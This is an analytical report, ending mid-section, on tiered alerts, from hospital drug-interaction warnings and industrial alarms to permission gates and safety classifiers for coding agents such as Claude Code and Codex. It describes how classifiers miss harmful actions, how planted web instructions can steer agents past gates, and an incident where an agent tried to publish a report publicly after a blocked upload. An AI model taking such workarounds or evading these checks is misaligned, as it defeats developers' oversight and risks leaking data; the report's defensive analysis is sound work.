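*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals over the year from February 2004. Both used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one ranked the warnings by severity.

| | Ranked warnings | Unranked warnings |
|---|---|---|
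| Warnings reviewed | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Compliance, all warnings | 29% | 10% |
| Compliance, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Compliance, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The ranked hospital used "hard stops" for the most severe interactions, so the 100% doesn't measure attention. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how the tiers worked in clinics in the same hospital group. At Level 1, the doctor could not continue the order without agreeing to stop one of the drugs. At Level 2, the doctor could keep both drugs but had to give a reason. Level 3 warnings appeared on the prescribing screen as information and required no response. Levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the gate outcomes "refuse", "ask" and "allow with a note".

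The moderately severe warnings are a fairer test, since the ranked hospital did not force compliance with them. Its doctors still complied almost three times as often, but ranking may not explain all of the difference. The hospitals had different staff, patients and ordering systems, and the comparison covers a single period, so doctors at the ranked hospital may have complied more often even before the tiers existed.

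Ranking also changed the number of interruptions. In the clinics, 77% of warnings were Level 3 and did not interrupt anyone. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the two-hospital results, suggests this is likely why compliance with Level 2 warnings was higher.

Doctors at the unranked hospital complied with 34% of the most severe warnings and 10% of the moderate ones, so they were partly telling them apart without tiers. However, Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of outpatient prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity warnings than the rest.

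### Removing a tier without changing the others

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) examines a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore that stopped showing interaction warnings of intermediate severity in January 2014 and kept the severe ones. The hospital did not redesign the remaining warnings, so those about interactions, duplicate prescriptions and allergies still appeared in the same window, font and colour.

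The researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after. They looked separately at orders that produced a single warning, because a doctor who cancels an order with several warnings could be responding to any of them.

| Type of warning | Number before | Accepted before | Number after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
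| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but this could have happened without any change in attention. Doctors accepted 398 of these warnings before the change and 175 after it. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings, and about as many severe warnings appeared in both periods, then before the change they would have accepted about 175 severe warnings and 223 of the 14,756 intermediate ones (1.5%). That would give the same overall rate of 2.1%. Knight and colleagues could not separate the two severities in the earlier data, and they acknowledge that the acceptance rate for severe warnings alone might not have improved. On these assumptions, the change also led to about 223 fewer cancelled orders, and some of those cancellations may have prevented harm.

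The duplicate and allergy warnings are a better test of whether attention recovers, because the hospital did not change the rules for showing them. More duplicate warnings appeared alone afterwards, because many had previously appeared alongside an intermediate interaction warning. Acceptance of duplicate warnings stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell slightly. We would expect this if attention does not return when the number of warnings falls.

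There are other explanations, though. The software issued duplicate warnings even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder several times a day, so many overrides were probably correct and acceptance had little room to rise. The total warning load also fell less than the interaction figures suggest. Doctors still saw at least one warning on 16.0% of orders, down from 25.6%.

### A top tier full of false alarms

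In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) examined a Belgian teaching hospital where physicians and pharmacists had sorted drug interactions into three risk groups. Doctors had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override a "very severe" warning, but they still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such warnings over two years.

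Most of these overrides were justified. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of them and recommended a change in only 453 (3.2%). If that share held for all 33,888 overrides, about 1,070 were mistakes. Doctors accepted the other 4,521 warnings. If all those acceptances were correct, doctors followed about 81% of the warnings they should have followed, but those made up only about 15% of all "very severe" warnings.

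Half of the warnings were about combining a newer type of oral blood thinner with another blood thinner. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days before or after an order, so it issued a warning even when a doctor was replacing one drug with the other. Pharmacists recommended a change in 1.1% of the overrides they reviewed for this combination, compared with 16% for the epilepsy drug valproic acid combined with certain antibiotics, although both combinations had the same label and required the same password.

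The label describes how bad an interaction would be but not how likely it is, so in the earlier notation it ranks warnings by *L* rather than by the expected loss, *pL*. An expert panel convened by Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues considered the likelihood of harm as important as its severity, but harder to judge without information about the patient (*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, 2013). The panel also noted that drug databases often disagree about which interactions are clinically significant, so one hospital's top tier may contain warnings that are missing from another's.

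### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

Other alarm systems, called likelihood alarms, rank alerts on several levels, with higher levels for alerts that are more likely to be true. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz.

In their own experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. While they did arithmetic, an alarm system checked 100 containers, about 30 of which were faulty. The students had to decide whether to repair each flagged container based only on the alert, because they could not inspect the containers. Each student used one of three alarm systems and learned beforehand how often each alert level was right. All three systems issued 68 alerts.

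| Alarm system | Level | Alerts | Share that were true | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The students acted on every red alert when 88% of them were true, and on almost no yellow alerts when only 18% were. They made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) also found that likelihood information made people more selective, especially when they were busy.

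Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students with three levels were treating yellow as an all-clear. If so, an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this. A person and a high-threshold ordinary alarm together missed fewer faults than a person with a low-threshold one or with either of the multi-level systems, even though the high-threshold alarm missed more faults on its own.

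The table suggests how this can happen. An alarm with a higher threshold, sounding only for the red and amber cases, would issue 34 alerts instead of 68 and flag about 23 of the 30 faulty containers instead of 29. Students acted on 56% of the one-level alarm's alerts, which would catch about 16 faulty containers. They would catch more with the higher threshold if they acted on at least 71% of its alerts. The same effect appears in the tiring-reviewer example, where a milder gate prevented more harm.

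These experiments support the idea that people trust a tier only when most of its alerts are true, at least when they cannot check the alerts themselves. The Belgian doctors could check, and they seem to have coped with a tier in which about 15% of warnings mattered. But they had to type nearly 34,000 reasons for overriding warnings, and almost all of those overrides were justified.

### Keeping the top tier small

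Industrial plants try to keep operators attentive to high-priority alarms by limiting how many alarms get that rating. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives targets based on the ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 standards and the EEMUA 191 guide. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In normal operation, each operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, which gives the operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the reading recover.

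If a much larger share of alarms has high priority, then according to the guidance, either the plant is grossly unsafe or the priorities are wrong. In that case, the guidance recommends reviewing the full list of alarms instead of fixing only the noisiest ones. Plants often exceed the limit. In a dissertation comparing company alarm data with the standards, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times their permitted share.

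exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* raises the question of whether such limits should apply to the alarms that engineers configure or to those that actually sound. The difference can be large. In the Belgian hospital, the blood-thinner combinations made up 2 of the 64 drug pairs that triggered "very severe" warnings, but half of the warnings themselves. The IChemE Safety Centre applies its target to the alarms that sound.

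The percentages are engineering benchmarks, and under the guidance, other industries should adjust them to their own circumstances. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive gives a principle that is easier to apply elsewhere: every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response. An approval prompt that gives the developer no basis for refusing would fail this test.

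### Setting alarms for each patient or symptom

Hospital wards can set different alarm limits for different patients. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 participants who used a patient monitor's default limits with 15 who used limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The adjusted-limits group had fewer alarms and responded to them at a significantly higher rate. The groups were small, and the adjustment may mainly have removed alarms that people were right to ignore, so the higher response rate does not prove that the adjusted-limits group was more attentive.

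*From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, discusses two options in addition to changing the alarm limits. One is to sound an alarm only if an abnormal reading persists, and the other is to replace alarms with scheduled reviews of trends. Scheduled reviews reduced the immediate alarm burden, but their success depended on how well nurses carried them out.

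When the total number of alarms is fixed, separate limits also determine which problems get any. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms with an overall alarm rate of 10%. With a shared risk threshold of 41%, the system never warned about anxiety or nausea, the two symptoms that worsened least often. When each symptom had an equal quota, all nine got alarms. For the reasons given earlier, the shared threshold is still better if the probabilities are accurate and every missed symptom is equally harmful. A clinic that considers nausea more serious than some other symptoms would need to give it more weight or a lower threshold.

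### Using better information instead of another tier

The software could sometimes avoid a false alarm by using information the hospital already has. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed 101,492 allergy warnings from one American hospital in 2023 in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Doctors overrode 98.9% of the warnings, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Only 9.7% of the warnings were for the exact drug listed as the allergen, and the rest were for related drugs.

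In 70% of cases, the patient had received the drug before. In 52%, the patient had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy, which suggests they could tolerate it. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital might be able to safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the warnings. Using the patient's history to separate harmless orders from harmful ones would improve the classifier, while adding a severity tier would only have changed how the same false alarms were displayed.

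The study was retrospective, and the hospital did not switch off any warnings. The lower figure is safer than the higher one because some patients had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Of the 1,074 warnings that doctors accepted, 718 were for drugs the patient had received before. Suppressing all warnings for previously received drugs would have removed two-thirds of the warnings doctors accepted, and the study did not determine how many of those had protected a patient.

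### What applies to agent approvals

The hospital evidence on hard stops applies most directly to agents, because hard stops work even when no one is paying attention. They suit actions that are almost never legitimate. In the clinics Paterno studied, Level 1 accounted for only 73 of 16,603 warnings. Such actions are harder to list for an agent, because harmful commands don't come in known pairs as drug interactions do.

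Just as minor warnings can be shown without interrupting people, a gate can let recoverable edits run and list them for the developer to look at later. This saves time, but the Baltimore results are a reason not to count on developers reading the remaining prompts more closely. The tiring-reviewer example may therefore overstate the benefit of showing fewer prompts to developers who already approve by habit.

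Even a large improvement from ranking might not be enough. In Paterno and colleagues' study, compliance with moderately severe warnings was 2.9 times as high at the hospital that ranked warnings by severity as at the one that didn't. If ranking prompts had the same effect on Anthropic's testers, the testers would have refused about 39% of the dangerous commands, less than half of the automatic reviewer's 89%.

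The most common reason doctors in the clinics overrode a Level 2 warning was that they would monitor the patient. Developers often can't rely on a later check. They can check an edit after approving it, but checking an upload afterwards is too late, so hospital override rates are a poor guide to what rate is acceptable for uploads.

Unlike a drug interaction, an attack on an agent can be designed to avoid a warning. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can steer the agent towards actions that the gate ranks as minor. Developers can also turn off the gate themselves, whereas a committee at the Baltimore hospital decided which warnings to remove. Too many false alarms in the top tier may therefore do more damage in a coding tool than in a hospital.

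## How do permission systems sort actions into classes?

Designers of phones and browsers had to decide which actions need a prompt long before coding agents existed. Android sorts app permissions by risk. It grants "normal" permissions, such as internet access, at installation without asking. An app needs the user's approval for "dangerous" permissions, such as camera, location and contacts, and since 2015 apps have asked for it while running. Because internet access counts as normal, an app that can read the user's contacts can send them anywhere without a second prompt.

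*How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) gives a procedure for choosing how a platform should grant permission for each type of action. The platform should grant permission automatically if the user can easily undo the result or if misuse would be merely annoying. If the user starts the action, the platform should treat the use of a control that it draws itself, such as a camera button, as consent. For other actions, it should show a confirmation prompt, or a warning at installation if the app needs access when nobody is there to answer.

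Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, written for people who add features to web browsers, also recommends avoiding prompts when possible. Its example is a website that asks to read the list of fonts on a computer. The request sounds harmless, but the list can help the site identify the computer, and few users could tell that from a prompt. The browser can instead show its own font menu and give the site only the font the user picks, so picking a font also grants permission.

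Chromium considers prompts suitable when people can judge whether the access is useful to them, can see how a site might abuse it, and get clear feedback while the site is using it. One sign of a useful prompt is that people reasonably accept it in some situations and decline it in others. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` meets these criteria poorly because the developer can't see what the script will do.

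### Claude Code: rules first, then a classifier

In Claude Code's manual mode, the type of tool determines whether the developer must approve an action and how long that approval can last. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, reading files in the project needs no approval. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, approval for file edits lasts until the session ends, while approval for a shell command or a web domain is permanent in that repository.

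Auto mode, which is now the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, puts each action through a fixed sequence. Anthropic gives the order, in which the first matching step usually decides:

1. The developer's own rules allow the action, refuse it or ask about it.
2. Reads and edits inside the project run.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

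The simple classes would be too broad without some exceptions. While auto mode is on, Claude Code sets aside allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule for all Python commands. It also sends edits to protected paths, including the `.git` folder, shell start-up files and its own settings, to the classifier, even if they are inside the project and an allow rule covers them. This makes sense because an edit to a start-up file can run code later, and an edit to the settings can change the gate.

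Claude Code handles deletion of the user's home folder or another critical path separately, and no allow rule can approve it. In a terminal session, the developer sees a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead, so the agent can keep working while the developer is away.

For the actions that reach the classifier, Anthropic divides the rules into four tiers.

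| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard denial | Blocks the action whatever the user has said | Sending private data outside |
| Soft denial | Blocks the action unless an exception or a specific request covers it | Overwriting a branch's history with a force push |
| Exception | Cancels a matching soft denial | Installing packages that the project already lists |
| Explicit request | Cancels any remaining soft denial | The user asks the agent to force-push a named branch |

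Anthropic explains that a developer can carry out an action under a hard denial only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. The developer's agreement doesn't override a hard denial, so the classifier can't let the action through by wrongly concluding that the developer agreed to it, its usual mistake in the misses that Anthropic examined.

A hard denial can fail because the classifier must first detect that an upload contains private data. An organisation can also write deny rules that match the text of a command before it reaches the classifier. These rules don't depend on a model's judgment, but they can miss equivalent commands. For example, a rule for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C folder push`, which also pushes. Soft denials are even weaker as company policy, because a developer can add an exception that overrides the organisation's.

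The boundaries between classes also change. In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to the main branch as an action the classifier blocked by default. The current rules allow it, though force pushes remain blocked and the classifier still checks what the push contains. A team that wants a person to approve every push can add an ask rule.

### Codex: the sandbox decides what needs review

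Codex first sorts commands by what they can reach. By default, commands can write only to the project folder and temporary directories and can't use the network (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). Codex runs commands that stay within those limits and requires approval for those that need to go beyond them. The `.git` folder and Codex's own settings are read-only even though they are inside the project. Codex was still enforcing file and network limits in November 2026, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes them for macOS, Linux and Windows.

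The operating system enforces the limits, so an action's class depends more on what the command tries to do than on its wording. If `setup.py` tries to send a file to an outside server, the network limit applies however routine the command looks. A gate that checks only the command would need the script's contents to detect the transfer.

The automatic reviewer judges only requests to cross the boundary, such as blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, 3 of the 720 reviewed actions ended with a question to the user. This is a 240-fold reduction in interruptions compared with manual approval, close to the 200-fold reduction they report for Codex in general.

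OpenAI has the reviewer grade each request as low, medium, high or critical risk. The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests if its policy allows them. High-risk requests also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk requests outright. The high and critical grades work much like soft and hard denials, respectively, in Claude Code.

For its internal use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) divides network destinations into three classes. Codex can reach expected destinations without asking, can't reach blocked ones such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Some read-only commands, such as those for viewing pull requests, can run outside the sandbox without approval.

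When too many ordinary actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends changing the boundary before changing the reviewer. For example, a developer might let Codex write to one more folder, or allow a single test command. *Auto-review* also warns against broad rules for `python` or `curl`, and this warning applies to workarounds that many users have already adopted.

### Kiro and GitHub Copilot: one standard for the remaining actions

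Kiro's rules could already allow an action, ask about it or deny it. In November 2026, Amazon added a fourth option, "evaluate", which sends the action to a model. According to Giri and Raina, if the user turns on this feature, called "Approve for me", the model reviews every action the user's rules don't cover. It runs those it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

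During a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. It sent about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user, or roughly 6 in every 1,000 actions overall. Before the change, Kiro had prompted users on about 158 of every 1,000 tool calls. The two figures come from different groups of users, and the lower one leaves out prompts from users' own ask rules, so the true reduction is uncertain.

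GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, sorts requests more simply. In its assisted permissions mode, which GitHub (2026) made generally available in October, a model evaluates requests to run a command, use a file path or open a web address. Requests it classifies as "clearly safe" go ahead, and the rest go to the user. An administrator can disable this mode or the one that allows everything. A separate local sandbox, which GitHub (2026) released earlier that month, can restrict access to files, networks and stored credentials, and an organisation can require its use.

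Kiro and Copilot appear to apply one standard to everything that reaches the model. Kiro's three answers correspond to a single score with two cut-offs, and Copilot's two answers correspond to a single score with one cut-off. A single standard can work well if the model requires stronger evidence of safety for an upload than for an edit, but neither company reports whether its model does.

Claude Code's block rules differ by class, but its classifier starts with the same quick yes-or-no check for every action it reviews. Anthropic instructs the classifier to err towards blocking at this step, whatever the action is. Flagged actions get a slower second review, and the rest run without one.

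| | Runs without model review | Reviewer can | After repeated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reads, project edits and actions that the user's narrower rules allow | Allow or refuse | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in total |
| Codex, automatic reviewer | Actions inside the sandbox | Allow or refuse | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
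| Kiro, "Approve for me" | Actions that the user's rules allow | Allow, ask or refuse | Prompts return after 3 steps in a row with a blocked action |
| Copilot, assisted permissions | Actions that need no permission | Allow or ask | Does not apply |

In the login example, Codex would delete the old build files without review because they are inside the project, while Claude Code would send the same `rm -rf` command to its classifier. When the agent tried to post the log containing the password, Codex's network limit would trigger a review. In Claude Code, the upload would fall under a hard denial if the classifier recognised the password. Copilot's model should decide that the upload is not clearly safe, and Copilot would then prompt the developer, who could still approve it.

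### What the classes are based on

Location is the easiest property to check, and both Claude Code and Codex check it early. It often serves as a substitute for reversibility, since version control can restore most files in a project. But version control can't restore a file that nobody has committed, and the default Codex sandbox lets an agent delete such a file without review. Claude Code's classifier has a rule against permanently destroying files that existed before the session.

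Whether a command can be undone depends on the state of the project as well as on the command. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so it does no damage when there are none. Anthropic says that Claude Code checks for uncommitted work before running commands of this kind and passes the result to the classifier. That result can change which class the command falls into.

For uploads and pushes, the destination often matters more than the command. A push that is routine to a team's private repository can be a leak to a public one. Claude Code trusts the project folder and the remote repositories that the developer had configured when the session began. Any remote the agent adds during the session remains untrusted, so the agent can't approve its own destination.

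Sorting actions by ownership covers cases like the one where an agent tried to delete the wrong job on a shared cluster. By default, the classifier lets Claude Code delete jobs that it created earlier in the same session. It blocks Claude Code from deleting a database or other lasting resource that it didn't create, unless the user named that resource. The classifier can't determine ownership from the command alone, so it needs a record of the session.

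Identical commands can also be classed differently depending on who asked for them. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only one action. As with Chromium's font menu, the user gives permission while describing what they want. If a user tells the agent not to push, the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, but that instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

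To decide what the user authorised, a reviewer needs evidence that the agent can't fake. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. A planted instruction on a web page therefore can't influence the classifier directly, but the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. According to OpenAI, the Codex reviewer does receive relevant tool output and the agent's visible messages, which give it more context but also expose it to more misleading text.

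### Why a refusal with a reason allows a stricter threshold

The four systems can do more than run or stop an action. Claude Code lets project edits run and leaves a record in the version history. When one agent hands work to another, Claude Code's classifier can add a security warning to the finished report and still deliver it. OpenAI's staff let low-risk actions run but log approvals, results and network decisions for later investigation. Refusing an action and giving the reason falls between these lighter responses and a prompt, and it lets the agent look for a safer route.

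When Claude Code blocks an action, it usually names the rule that the action broke, such as the one on data exfiltration. Codex returns the reviewer's explanation and tells the agent to continue only by a substantially safer route, or to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of refusals. A Claude Code user can also give a reason by adding a comment when answering "No". The agent then receives the comment and continues, whereas a plain "No" in the main conversation ends its turn. The comment lets the user specify whether they object to the command or to the whole approach.

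Under the rule given earlier, a gate that can only allow or refuse should refuse an action when the probability of harm is above *R* / (*R* + *L*), where *R* is the loss from a mistaken refusal and *L* the loss from allowing a harmful action. For a given *L*, a less harmful mistaken refusal therefore justifies a stricter threshold.

The earlier example assigned a loss of 1 to a prompt and 5 to a mistaken refusal that ends the task. Suppose instead that the agent receives a reason for the refusal and can try again, and that the retry adds a loss of 0.1. If the agent finds another route four times in seven, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and asks the user the other three times, the average loss from a mistaken refusal is 0.1 + 3/7 ≈ 0.53.

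| After a mistaken refusal | Cost | Refuse above, if a miss costs 10 | Refuse above, if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task ends | 5 | 33% | 0.50% |
| The agent always has to ask the user | 1.1 | 10% | 0.11% |
| The agent finds another route four times in seven and otherwise asks | 0.53 | 5% | 0.05% |

Most of the benefit comes from giving the agent a way to ask. Even if the agent never found another route, the cut-off for the less serious class would fall from 33% to 10%. This matters because the recovery rate is the least certain number in the calculation, based on only seven refusals, some of which were probably correct. When a refusal is mistaken, the blocked action may have been the only good way to do the task, as may have happened in the AttriGuard test.

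The last row also implies a lower penalty for refusing a harmless action than for asking about it, 0.53 compared with 1. On those figures, a gate should refuse first and let the agent ask later if it has to. Claude Code and Codex mostly work this way, while Copilot asks immediately.

A very strict threshold can undermine the assumption behind it, which is that an agent can easily retry after a mistaken refusal. In the worked example's irreversible class, where the penalty for a miss is 1,000, cutting the penalty for a mistaken refusal from 5 to 0.53 moves the best threshold from about 0.65 to −0.47. The gate then misses 0.7% of harmful actions instead of 8.8%, but it refuses 68% of harmless ones instead of 26%. At that rate it would probably refuse many of the agent's alternatives too, so the agent could no longer retry easily. The best threshold lies between the two, and finding it requires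 tests in which the agent continues after each refusal.

Retries can also be dangerous, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try an alternative that is worse than the original action. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that attempt. Codex's refusal message includes an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer.

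Occasional workarounds barely change where the threshold should be. If the agent caused the same harm by another route after one in ten correct refusals, the 5% cut-off in the table would rise only to about 5.5%. But the harm would still occur in those cases whatever the threshold, so the gate has to check each retry as carefully as the first attempt.

### When refusals keep coming

Repeated refusals may mean that the gate has misinterpreted the task or that the agent keeps trying to do something harmful. Another retry is unlikely to help in either case, so three of the systems set a limit.

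Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks covers the whole session, and the count resets only after it has triggered a return to prompts. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless actions it reviewed, an agent would reach that limit after about 2,000 of them. Codex's second limit, as of May 2026, was 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews within a single turn, a 20% rate that occasional false alarms over a long task would not reach. The limit of three in a row detects an agent stuck on one obstacle, since false alarms tend to cluster when the agent keeps trying similar actions.

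In an interactive session, Claude Code then goes back to prompting the user, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In an unattended run with no way to prompt anyone, it keeps refusing while the agent continues with whatever else it can do. The original design, described in Anthropic's March 2026 account, ended the run instead.

Codex interrupts the agent's turn. The user can then approve one recently refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer receives that approval as context and can refuse again. If the check fails, for example because the reviewer times out, the action doesn't run. After a timeout, the agent gets a message that the timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe.

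When the system returns to prompts, the person has to judge the actions that the model considered most dangerous. In an example from Giri and Raina, Kiro's model repeatedly blocks the agent's steps, and Kiro then asks the user about a command that would display stored Amazon cloud credentials. The prompt includes the reason for the block, and the user can allow the command once or create a permanent rule for it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, though their prompts didn't include a reason. Users may answer more carefully when prompts are rare and explain the danger, but a user who creates a permanent rule will not be prompted the next time.

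## How much does a better classifier gain?

A better classifier can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. A lower miss rate alone does not show that a classifier has improved, because a stricter threshold would also lower it. A fair comparison uses miss rates at the same false alarm rate.

### What a second look does

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the quick check in Claude Code's classifier, both alone and combined with the slower review of whatever it flags.

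| | Harmless actions stopped | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic attempts to send data out missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Both steps use the same model and input. They differ only in the final instruction, which requires the second review to reason before it answers.

Of 1,000 harmless actions, the quick check flags 85. The second review releases 81 of these and blocks 4, or about 5% of the harmless actions it reviews. Of 1,000 overeager actions, the quick check flags 934. The second review blocks 830 of these and releases 104, or about 11% of the harmful actions it reviews. It releases 4% of the synthetic attempts to send data out.

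The quick check alone would block too many harmless actions. An agent would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both steps. If one in 1,000 of the actions under review is harmful, the second review prevents about 81,000 mistaken refusals per million actions but lets through 104 more harmful actions. Adding the second review is worthwhile unless missing a harmful action is more than about 780 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. It is therefore worthwhile if a miss is 10 times as bad, but not if a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

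### A better curve, or another point on the same one?

False alarms fell and misses rose, so the two rows of the table could be a strict and a mild setting of a single classifier, with both points on one ROC curve. To tell whether the second review adds anything, we need to know how many harmful actions the quick check would miss if it also stopped only 0.4% of harmless ones.

If the quick check's scores form two bell curves of equal width, its error rates imply that the curves' means are 2.9 standard deviations apart. Raising its threshold until it stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions would make it miss about 41% of overeager ones. At that same rate, both steps together miss 17%, which implies a separation of 3.6. For the synthetic attempts to send data out, the separation rises by a similar amount, from 3.5 to 4.2. On this assumption, the second review improves the trade-off between blocking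 harmless actions and missing harmful ones. The gain comes from reasoning before answering, since the model and the input stay the same.

The 41% is an extrapolation. Anthropic published only one point on the quick check's curve, and real scores may not be normally distributed. If most harmful actions scored far above everything else, the quick check might do nearly as well at a higher threshold.

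### How far 52 examples go

Anthropic's false alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions, which puts the true rate between about 0.3% and 0.5% with 95% confidence. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from 8% to 30%, also with 95% confidence. The second review's 11% release rate rests on only about five actions, and the true rate could be from 3% to 22%.

With so few examples, Anthropic could easily overlook a large improvement. If it tested each version on a separate set of harmful actions, it would need about 240 per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 17% to 8.5%. It would need fewer if it tested both versions on the same actions.

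These ranges don't include errors from how Anthropic chose the 52 actions. It took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set is missing harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those are probably harder to detect, which would make the true miss rate higher. Anthropic also tuned the quick check on this set, so the 6.6% is likely optimistic.

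### Giving the classifier more to go on

Later in 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of attacks the classifier missed. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it rules about where different kinds of data may go and more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a project has uncommitted work.

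Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic did not report how the false alarm rate changed, so part of the gain could come from a stricter threshold. The newly missed attacks suggest that the threshold does not explain all of it, because a stricter threshold on the same scores catches everything that a milder one does, although new misses could also occur because a model's answers vary between runs. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, the separation grew by about 0.3 standard deviations. A classifier that started with a false alarm rate of 0.4% would have had to accept about 0.9% to cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% by moving the threshold alone.

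Giving the classifier more text does not always help. Anthropic found that including the agent's own messages and the output of its tools made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. It suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence over the decision. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, leaving only the actions, the classifier had its lowest miss rate but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

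A classifier can also learn from a person's past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in invented situations, then trained a model to predict their answers. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests improved its accuracy by 10.8%. The full system, which also learned from people with similar preferences, reached 85.1%. When it answered only if it was confident, it reached 94.4%, but it left some decisions unmade.

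The model's precision (92.8%) and recall (85.2%) imply that about 70% of the decisions had the same answer, if both figures cover the same decisions as the overall accuracy. Always guessing that answer would then have done about as well as the model without history, so the starting point was low. The participants were also stating preferences about imaginary data sharing, and often granted too much or too little. A model trained on the approvals of developers who accept 97% of prompts might learn little more than their habit of accepting.

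### Do larger models judge better?

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended. They do not give error rates for each model. As of April 2026, Codex's automatic reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved, and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

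Other support for larger models is weaker. A larger model barely improved the scores in Turan's test. Changing the model in Yang and colleagues' comparison mostly shifted the balance between blocking too much and blocking too little. A stronger model can make better use of the evidence it receives, which may be what OpenAI observed, but it has no advantage if the evidence is missing.

### When harmful and harmless actions get the same score

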